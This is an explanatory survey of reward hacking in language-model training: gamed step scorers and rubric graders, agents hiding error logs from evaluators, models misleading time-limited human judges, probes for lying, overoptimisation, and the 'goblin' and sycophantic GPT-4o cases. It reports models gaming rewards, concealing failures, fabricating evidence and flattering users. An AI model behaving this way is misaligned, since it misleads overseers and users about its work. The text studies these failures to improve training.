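To train a policy or choose between solutions, a developer usually has to combine the step scores into one number, and each way of doing so has a weakness. If a solution's steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the average is 0.67. Adding three restatements that score 0.95 each raises the average to 0.81 without fixing the bad step. Using the lowest score instead prevents this, because it stays at 0.2. But the minimum gives no credit for progress, so it doesn't penalise a solution that avoids mistakes by saying nothing.

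In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) measured how such edits affect five public step scorers. They used 4,687 solutions to mathematics problems, and had a language model insert an error into the middle of many correct solutions to get enough wrong ones. They then added redundant steps, reordered steps that did not depend on each other, or inserted words such as "clearly". None of these edits should change whether a solution is correct. The table gives the correlation between each scorer's ratings and the correctness of the solutions. For comparison, it includes an ordinary chat model prompted to judge the steps.

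| Scorer | Original solutions | Redundant steps added | Steps reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (chat model) | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Four of the scorers became less correlated with correctness, though none lost the correlation entirely. Redundant steps raised the Qwen model's score by more than a tenth in 47.6% of solutions. Words of confidence had much less effect, lowering the correlation by at most 0.02. Some of the losses from reordering may reflect real damage to the reasoning. Annotators checked 500 edited solutions and judged that reordering had caused such damage in 11.3% of the ones they saw. The researchers removed solutions that failed the check, but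 people had not examined most of the set.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found much less sensitivity to style in 7-billion-parameter models from the Skywork and Qwen series. Rephrasing steps, or making them wordier or terser, changed scores by at most 0.04 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. These edits did not change the number of steps, and for the Qwen model they used the lowest step score instead of an average. These two facts may explain much of the difference between the two studies.

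The same scorers responded inconsistently to logical errors. Pairing a solution with an unrelated question should have ruined its score, but lowered it by only 0.32 on average for Qwen and 0.20 for Skywork. (The paper's discussion of the distributions describes Skywork as the stricter of the two, so the ranking is unclear.) When the researchers inserted unwarranted assumptions into the reasoning, Qwen's score dropped to nearly zero for some solutions and barely moved for others. This fits the finding about missing questions by Xu and colleagues, who also found that changing numbers or breaking the flow of the steps altered scores a good deal. Step scorers appear to detect whether each step fits its neighbours more reliably than whether the solution answers the question.

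Tiwari and colleagues then trained a small policy (1.5 billion parameters) on problems from a difficult school mathematics competition, using the scores as the only reward. With the smaller Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen scorer, the policy soon produced only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mathematical mistake, and the reward reached 1.0.

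To see what the Skywork scorer had credited, the researchers rephrased the trained policy's solutions to a later year's problems. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain depended on wording. The rest survived rephrasing, but it didn't reflect successful reasoning either, since accuracy had hardly improved.

The experiment is a hard test of the scorers because the policy could solve almost none of these problems. With so few correct samples, the covariance rule implies that even a perfect detector of correct answers would have had little to credit, though a perfect step scorer could still have credited partial progress. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models detect fluency and do not verify reasoning. Their rewording results don't support so broad a claim, because rewording alone hardly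 changed the scores of ordinary solutions.

Larger models seem to resist deliberate attacks better. The researchers searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On eight solutions not used in the search, the best string raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.31 to 0.92. These strings consisted mostly of formatting marks and connectives such as "Therefore". The larger Skywork model's average score rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and Qwen's fell.

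### Rubrics

Most open-ended answers have no steps that anyone can mark right or wrong. For these, developers increasingly use a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt. A language model decides whether the answer meets each one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the usual formula,

R = Σₖ wₖsₖ / Σₖ wₖ

where sₖ is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 if not, and wₖ is the criterion's weight. A rubric for the question about 91 might give 3 points for the right verdict, 2 for the factorisation and 1 for defining a prime number. An answer with the verdict and the definition would score 4/6, or 0.67.

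A rubric judges each criterion separately, but the formula adds the results into one number, which training then applies to every token, including tokens that have nothing to do with any criterion. Once all the sampled answers have the right verdict and the factorisation, only the definition still earns credit. Developers can see which criteria an answer met, which they can't learn from an ordinary reward model's single score, but the policy-gradient rule does not use that information.

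*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies two ways this can go wrong, using medical and scientific questions. The first is that the grader wrongly marks a criterion as met. The researchers trained one set of policies with GPT-4o-mini as a cheap grader and another with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies then regraded the answers. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

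| Grader used in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On medical answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly marked criteria as met in only 10.3% of its judgements. That percentage covers all criteria, so it is not directly comparable with the table. Still, a grader's error rate before training is a poor guide to the errors it will make during training, because the policy is rewarded more for answers that the grader overrates and so produces them more often.

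Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the answer met only part of a criterion that required several things. In about 35%, the grader credited something the answer had only implied or left out. In the rest, it credited a related idea, or general relevance to the topic, instead of the specific point. A policy can exploit these failures to check substance closely by producing text that touches on the right subjects.

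*OPD Before RL* reports that policies learned to claim that their own answers were correct or met the rubric, and that the grader could reward these claims. Regrading the answers with instructions to ignore such claims when unsupported showed how much they had affected the scores.

A more accurate grader cannot fix the second problem, a rubric that leaves things out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same panel compare the medical policy trained with the better grader against the policy before training. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

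The makeup of the rubrics may explain this. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, those that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require it to be true or to avoid something carried only 8.6%. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could mislead or ramble. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the first kind of criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second, down slightly from 51.6%. The new proxy for quality is coverage, and longer answers with more claims tend to cover more.

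This explanation rests on correlations, because the researchers did not retrain with a more balanced rubric. They also trained each configuration only once. They compared the panel with medical and scientific experts on individual criteria, but did not check the judges' overall preference for the original answers against human judgment. GPT-OSS-120B, the better grader, costs much more to run than GPT-4o-mini, and Mahmoud and colleagues give this as one reason developers still train with weak graders.

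## When the evaluator cannot see the outcome

Suppose a coding assistant reports "All tests passed" and the user sees only that report. The user will give it the same rating whether or not the assistant ran any tests. These ratings provide no training signal for a reward model to score the two cases differently, even if the model receives a full record of what the assistant did. More ratings would not help, because each one depends only on the report.

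This limit is separate from the statistical one. When correctness and formatting are correlated in the training pairs, a developer can look for exceptions. Here the developer may already have pairs of responses that differ in substance, but the evaluator cannot detect the difference.

### A robot hand in front of a camera

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents using people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, describes a robot that was meant to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

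The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth. Collecting more comparisons of the old clips would not have worked, because a hand in front of an object and a hand around it looked alike from that camera. Correcting for careless answers would not have worked either. Christiano and colleagues already assumed a 10% chance that an evaluator responds at random, but that covers only errors that vary from one comparison to the next, not a mistake that every evaluator makes because of where the camera is.

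### Hidden errors and unwanted proof

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse such cases mathematically. Let s be everything that happened, G(s) its true value, and O(s) what the evaluator observes. The evaluator considers each sequence of events s′ that might explain the observation, gives it a probability B(s′ | O(s)), and judges by the average value:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all s′

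If the evaluator chooses between observations according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with G_obs as the score, an ordinary reward model trained on unlimited comparisons learns G_obs up to a constant. Two outcomes with the same observation have the same G_obs, however much their true values differ. Training then favours the policy with the highest average G_obs.

In the paper's simplest example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The evaluator sees only a log. The agent can add a suffix to the installation command that discards error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace. The true value is 11 if both installations succeed, 1 if the agent stops after the drivers, −4 if CUDA fails and the log records it, and −5 if CUDA fails and the agent hides it. (The last figure includes a penalty of 1 for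 hiding the error, which the paper leaves adjustable.)

If a log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, the agent either stopped or hid a failure. An evaluator who considers these equally likely values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. A recorded failure is valued at −4, so hiding a failure raises the evaluator's valuation by two points while making the true outcome one point worse. The table gives the average values when CUDA installs successfully half the time.

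| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value | Apparent value, evaluator 50% suspicious of a silent log | Apparent value, evaluator 90% suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA, errors logged | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA, errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

With the less suspicious evaluator, training favours hiding errors. This happens whenever the evaluator's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), where r is the penalty for hiding. Here, that threshold is 83%. Lang and colleagues call the result deceptive inflation because the policy gains by making evaluators overestimate its performance more.

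Greater suspicion solves the problem in this case but can cause another. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time. The agent should then stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, because trying to install CUDA is worth −2.5 on average. But an evaluator who is 90% suspicious values the silent log at −4.4, so training favours an openly logged attempt that will probably fail. The paper uses the term overjustification for when the policy accepts a worse outcome to avoid being underrated.

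A policy may also do something the evaluator dislikes to make its successes visible. In a second example, the agent can install NumPy, a Python library, and by default the log records only errors. If the log is silent, the installation may have succeeded, or the agent may never have attempted it. The agent can choose a verbose log that shows the installation succeeded, but the evaluator dislikes the clutter. When the simulated evaluator saw only a 10% chance that a silent log meant success, the trained policy chose the verbose log. At 90%, it skipped the installation, since the evaluator would probably assume it had succeeded.

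The paper proves that, compared with the truly best policy, the policy favoured by training must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both if three conditions hold: the events fully determine what the evaluator observes, the best policy does not maximise apparent value, and the favoured policy does not maximise true value.

These results assume that the evaluator's beliefs do not depend on the policy. An evaluator who knew exactly what the policy tends to do, and reasoned perfectly, would value it correctly on average without observing anything. Lang and colleagues consider such an evaluator unrealistic, but a real one who discovered that an agent hides errors would at least become more suspicious. The examples also involve a single known evaluator and a few possible events, so they show which incentives exist but provide little evidence of how strong they are in practice.

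### Evaluators who run out of time

An evaluator can also miss an error in plain view. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two 7-billion-parameter language models, one for reading comprehension and one for programming.

For reading comprehension, 35 people judged answers to questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. All had experience of such work, and many were teachers, writers or editors. Each question had two options, and the model argued for the one it chose. Evaluators had the passage but only three minutes. For programming, ten students judged whether programs were correct. They had ten minutes and could write test cases and run the code. In both tasks, evaluators earned more money for correct decisions.

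The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using a reward model based on either people's judgements of similar arguments or votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

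| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate before training | After | Wrong answers accepted before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators approved of the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although correctness hardly improved. With the first reward, evaluators' decisions became less accurate than a coin toss. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't trying less hard.

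The trained reading model fabricated more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one case, its program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. The experiment's design partly explains the programming result, because training rewarded passing simple tests and the evaluators then relied on simple tests.

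A later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025), casts doubt on how far these figures apply to ordinary RLHF. Chandna and colleagues reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They describe their own evidence as partial, but argue that the bugs alone threaten the conclusions.

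Wen and colleagues' summary of their training data lists the question and the answer options, but not the passage, as inputs to the reading model and the first reward model. If the list is complete, that reward model could not have checked an argument against the passage and could only have judged how it sounded. But some of the trained model's arguments appear to quote the passage, so the list may be incomplete.

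*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related result from a different experiment, in which more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating after RLHF, a 48% increase. Empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and misleading but true statements all became more frequent. This is evidence that training can increase both ratings and misleading language, but the experiment did not measure whether evaluators made more mistakes, which is the claim the critique disputes.

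The robot hand example shows that evaluators can be fooled. But given the critique, Wen and colleagues' percentages are poor estimates of how often standard training produces models that fool evaluators.

### Punishing lies and punishing detected lies

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares "negative reward for lying" with "negative reward for getting caught lying". They are the same reward function in practice, even though the first seems sensible and the second dangerous, because the penalty applies only when someone or something detects the lie.

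For example, suppose a policy gains 2 points from a lie but loses 10 if an evaluator detects it. If the probability of detection is d, the lie is worth 2 − 10d on average. Training therefore discourages lies that evaluators detect more than 20% of the time and encourages those they detect less often. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers the threshold to 2%, but a lie that nobody can detect still gains 2 points.

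Unpredictable checks help with some lies. If an evaluator investigates one answer in four at random, and an investigation always exposes a lie, the policy loses half a point on average for each lie and can't benefit from timing its lies. However, this only works if investigations reveal the truth, which again depends on what the evaluator can observe.

Byrnes draws a much broader conclusion in *Reward Function Design* about what he calls "behaviorist" rewards, which depend only on visible actions and the state of the world. He argues that such rewards will eventually produce AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to break the rules, because undetected rule-breaking will repeatedly have been rewarded.

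Besides the equivalence of the two penalties, that prediction requires the policy to tell undetected lies during training and benefit from them, because reward can only reinforce lies the policy actually tells. If it tells none, a rule against all lying and a rule against detectable lying earn the same reward, and which one the policy follows depends on what it learned earlier and how it generalises. Byrnes is mainly concerned with future systems that learn in a more brain-like way, but he thinks the argument applies equally to language models if their abilities come to depend overwhelmingly on reinforcement learning instead of pretraining.

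### Information the evaluator lacks

Some proposed remedies let the evaluator tell apart outcomes that previously looked the same, as the white lines in the robot's scene did. Modelling the evaluator's beliefs, as Lang and colleagues suggest, instead makes better use of feedback the developer already has.

A developer who knows what the evaluator believes can sometimes work out the true reward from the feedback. In the NumPy example, the evaluator's opinion of a silent log is a known mixture of two values. Each value is a sum of rewards for individual steps, and the same steps occur in other logs, so the developer can work out what a silent success is worth. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors. Feedback determines only the average value of the two cases, so a reward function can give a huge value to success with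 errors suppressed and still fit every comparison. In four simulated cases, a method that knew the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy three times, once by what the researchers consider luck. To use such a method, a developer would have to know those beliefs, which differ from person to person.

AI assistance can help an evaluator use information already on the screen, as when an assistant finds the relevant paragraph in a 5,000-token passage. It can also add information, as when an assistant reruns an installation with error messages switched on. Either kind of assistance can be wrong, and Wen and colleagues point out that most research on AI assistance had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. In their programming task, evaluators could run the code but still accepted many wrong programs, which shows that the usefulness of tools depends on the tests people choose.

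A control experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests how much complete information could help. They retrained their models with true correctness as the reward, which for programs meant passing every test, 34 per problem on average. Correctness improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than before. Few real tasks have such a reward, but Lang and colleagues suggest that a developer might check a small sample thoroughly and combine the results with less thorough judgements of the rest.

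Delayed feedback adds information when the consequences reveal what happened. A user who later tries to run a CUDA program will find out whether CUDA works. If it doesn't, the user may still not know whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. Some mistakes have no visible consequences for years, or ever. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating hindsight instead of waiting for it. A simulation can make evaluators consider consequences they would have overlooked, but it can't give them facts about the actual outcome that the simulator doesn't have.

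An evaluator can also use a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal states. If the network represents a claim as false while asserting it, a probe might detect this even when the text shows no sign of it. Wen and colleagues tried a similar kind of probe that had scored 99.3% (chance is 50%) at detecting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on their own models. Perhaps those models did not represent their answers as wrong, which would leave a probe nothing to detect.

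*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) gives more encouraging evidence for lying and sycophancy. Training against sycophancy reduced it from 28% to 2% in one model and from 52% to 28% in another. Probes trained on either lying or sycophancy still detected the other about as well as before, so the internal signal survived a large change in behaviour. But that training targeted the behaviour, not the probe's reading. If the reading were part of the reward, the model could also score well by changing its internal states so that the probe no longer detects its lies.

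## What policies learn when trained on an imperfect reward

Even when a reward model gives length only a modest weight, a policy trained on it can learn mostly to write longer responses. Training moves the policy towards whatever raises the score most easily, and writing more is usually much easier than being right more often.

### Cheap features first

In the earlier example of noisy measurement, the reward model gave substance a weight of 0.43 and length a weight of 0.29, although the labellers cared only about substance. Let s and l be the amounts of substance and length that training adds to the policy's answers. Suppose the cost of adding them is (5s² + l²)/2, so substance costs five times as much as length. Training then looks for the values that maximise

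t(0.43s + 0.29l) − (5s² + l²)/2

where t is the strength of the optimisation. Setting the derivatives to zero gives s = 0.43t/5 and l = 0.29t. With the unrounded weights (3/7 and 2/7), the policy adds 3.3 times as much length as substance, and 69% of its gain in score comes from length.

The cost represents how far the policy has to change. In RLHF, the penalty for drift has a similar effect. Longer answers are already common among a policy's samples, so making them more frequent takes little drift. Correct answers to hard questions may be very rare, so making them common may take much more.

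So far, true quality still rises, only more slowly than the score. It can fall if readers dislike padding. Suppose extra length lowers quality by l²/4:

| Strength of optimisation (t) | Substance added | Length added | Gain in score | Change in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.12 | +0.07 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.24 | +0.09 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 1.14 | 0.47 | +0.02 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 1.71 | 0.71 | −0.22 |

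The reward model is the same in every row. A developer who stopped at t = 2 would report a success, but continuing to t = 6 would produce a policy worse than the original, even though its gain in score would be three times the gain at t = 2.

A policy can end up giving almost no correct answers when the reward also accepts a surface feature that is very easy to produce. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, describes an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a policy solved arithmetic problems. The reward accepted correct answers but also, by design, any answer containing a trigger, the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate reward. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on how much the trigger raised the reward and how often the policy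 already used it before training, much as the covariance rule would predict. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because its advantage over trying to solve the problem was too small.

### Overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true quality of a language model's answers changes as the model is optimised against a learned reward. Using human judgements would have taken a very large number of labels, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard for true quality. They had the gold model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised against the smaller models with either best-of-n sampling or proximal policy optimisation. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose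 and then fell.

To measure how far optimisation had moved the policy, they used the KL divergence, the average of log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over the new policy's answers. This is the same quantity that the RLHF penalty limits. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives about 5.9. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score was approximately

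R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

α determines the early gains, and β determines how quickly they shrink. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting quality at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to the starting quality at about 2.7 times that distance. If the cost in the invented example stands for KL divergence, then t is proportional to d and true quality follows the first formula exactly, though this match does not show that the real curves arose in the same way.

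Gao and colleagues chose both formulas because they fitted the data. They settled on the first using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They expect the second to fail very close to the starting point, where its slope becomes infinite.

Larger reward models had a lower β, so quality took longer to decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but the two peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The usual drift penalty only made training stop sooner and did not raise the gold score a policy reached at a given KL divergence, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

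Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall. If its score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the gold score rises by half a point on average for every point the reward model's score rises, however high that score goes. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to policies producing answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Their example is again length. Longer answers may always be better within the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length without limit, even though quality stops improving at some point. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

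The experiment used a reward model in place of people, so it left out the effects of labellers' mistakes. A policy could not gain by exploiting errors in the gold model's scores, as the robot hand did by fooling its evaluators, because those scores were correct by definition. Overoptimisation against real human feedback could therefore be worse than in this experiment.

Later work supports the general shape more firmly than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. The second formula also fitted these results, which used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score, but a quadratic in d (the form of the first formula) had a similar error. Smaller models and those allowed less drift relied more on simple features such as length.

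Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K the KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit, and more data raises it very slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37%.

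Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and learned reward models of up to 4 billion. The highest gold score achievable with each reward model grew roughly with √(log M), a fit that explained 95% to 99% of the variation. A plain log M fit almost as well for the smallest reward models, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square-root form. They selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training policies, and they used no human labels.

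### Creature words in GPT-5 models

OpenAI's reward for the "Nerdy" personality tended to favour the word "goblin". Few features are easier for a model to add, since it can put the word in a metaphor without changing anything else in the answer.

The habit became noticeable after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention creatures a few times asked to include them in a check of verbal tics. The check found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not look alarming at the time. After GPT-5.4, a second analysis found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

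Part of that difference came from the personality's instructions, which asked for playful language. To find out whether training had also contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward stood out from the other reward signals for giving higher scores to the outputs with these words. Because the comparison was between answers to the same task, this result can't be explained by some tasks attracting both creatures and high scores.

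OpenAI proposes that a feedback loop spread the habit to answers without the Nerdy instructions. In this loop, the reward makes the model mention creatures more often, and developers then reuse some of its answers as examples for it to imitate. This strengthens the habit and separates it from the personality. A search of GPT-5.5's imitation data found many examples with goblins and gremlins and suspiciously many with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

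OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex forbidding talk of these and other creatures unless clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction.

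This account is good evidence that the reward favoured the words and that the habit persisted outside the setting where developers applied the reward. It is weaker evidence of how the habit spread, because OpenAI does not report comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without the reward, and its remedies changed the reward and the imitation data together.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

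The second case involved more serious behaviour than a stray word. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that their relative weights shape the result. The update it examines added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

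A weighted sum can change direction in this way even if no single signal changes. Suppose a flattering sentence lowers the primary reward by 3 points and raises the user-rating reward by 4. With 10% of the weight on user ratings, flattery lowers the total by 2.3 points. With 50%, it raises the total by half a point. Training favours flattery once user ratings receive more than 3/7 of the weight, or about 43%. OpenAI has not published its real weights. It also thinks that changes to memory and data, which had each looked beneficial when tested alone, may have contributed.

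OpenAI's standard evaluations before release raised no concern, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The user trial was also a weak check because it measured whether users liked the answers, and the new reward signal came from the same kind of feedback. A feature that wins approval without helping would pass both. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the same episode, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight.

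### Training on length alone

In both cases, people traced an unwanted habit back to a reward. Experiments with deliberately crude rewards undermine the reverse inference, that a better policy shows its reward could distinguish good answers from bad ones.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT (answers to general questions), Stack (answers to technical questions) and RLCD (conversations). They grouped answers from before and after ordinary RLHF by length. If training had improved answers in ways other than length, reward scores should have risen within each group. On WebGPT, improvement within groups accounted for only 2% of the gain in reward.

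They then replaced the learned reward with

R = 1 − |length / L − 1|

where L is a target length between 120 and 250 tokens. This reward contains no information about what an answer says. The table gives the share of comparisons in which a simulated judge, made up of language models imitating human annotators, preferred each method's answers to those of the policy before reinforcement learning.

| Dataset | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Longest of eight answers, no further training | Share of learned reward's gain not due to length |
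|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% | 2.0% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% | 27.2% |

Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may be biased, but a preference for long answers could explain only part of these results. Training on length also improved something else about the answers. On WebGPT, the length-trained policy beat the original policy with answers averaging 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the original policy gave an average of 141 tokens and no improvement over that policy.

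The researchers suggest that the drift penalty led the policy to add description rather than repeat itself. Repetition could also reach the target, but repetitive text is improbable under the original policy and so incurs a large penalty. Adding description is a more natural way to write a longer answer. When they removed the penalty, the win rate fell from 56% to 53% on WebGPT and from 64% to 51% on RLCD, but barely fell on Stack. If this explanation is right, much of the knowledge of what a good long answer looks like came from the policy itself.

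The learned rewards captured more than answer length. On RLCD, the reward model picked the preferred answer 80% of the time, while always picking the longer answer would have been correct 63.1% of the time. The extra accuracy did not lead to a better policy in this experiment.

### Word overlap with a good answer

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied BLEU, an old measure from machine translation, to chatbot answers. BLEU counts how many of an answer's sequences of one to four words also occur in a reference answer, and penalises answers that are too short. With five references written by strong language models, BLEU agreed with human choices between answers 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer.

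The team then trained three models on 5,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, using different rewards. They also trained each model simply to imitate the reference answers. The table gives average scores across four instruction-following benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before | Reward model | Word overlap | Random reward | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 35.3 | 40.0 |
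| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 36.2 | 33.8 | 25.8 | 32.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 31.6 | 32.2 | not tested | 33.2 |

Human evaluators also rated the answers of models trained on word overlap about as highly as those of models trained with the reward model.

BLEU only measures word overlap, but the reference text already contains the substance of a good answer. In one of the paper's examples, which asks for the world's population in 2000, an answer containing "6.1" matches the reference and an answer with a wrong figure does not. When a weak model with half a billion parameters wrote the references, BLEU's agreement with people dropped to 60.9%, lower than the agreement from always choosing the longer answer. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where equivalent expressions can share few words. Chang and colleagues chose the 5,000 prompts because the starting model's answers had low overlap with the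 references. That choice suits their method, although the reward model performed similarly on prompts chosen for it.

### Random rewards in mathematics

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that a random reward, which contains no information about whether an answer is correct, could improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. The usual reward in this kind of training is 1 if a program finds the final answer correct and 0 otherwise. When the researchers replaced it with a coin toss, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, rewarding only answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1, and rewarding any answer that put something in the box for the final result raised it by 13.8.

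This is puzzling under the covariance rule, because the average covariance between a coin toss and any feature of an answer is zero. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a part of the training algorithm that stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set fraction, often 20%. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, which is impossible to reach, so clipping never blocks an increase but does stop a decrease at 0.72. Random pushes up and down therefore don't quite cancel, and the policy does more of what it already tended to do.

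One such tendency in this model was to write Python code while reasoning, although it could not run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% of the time when they did not. Training on random and other uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%.

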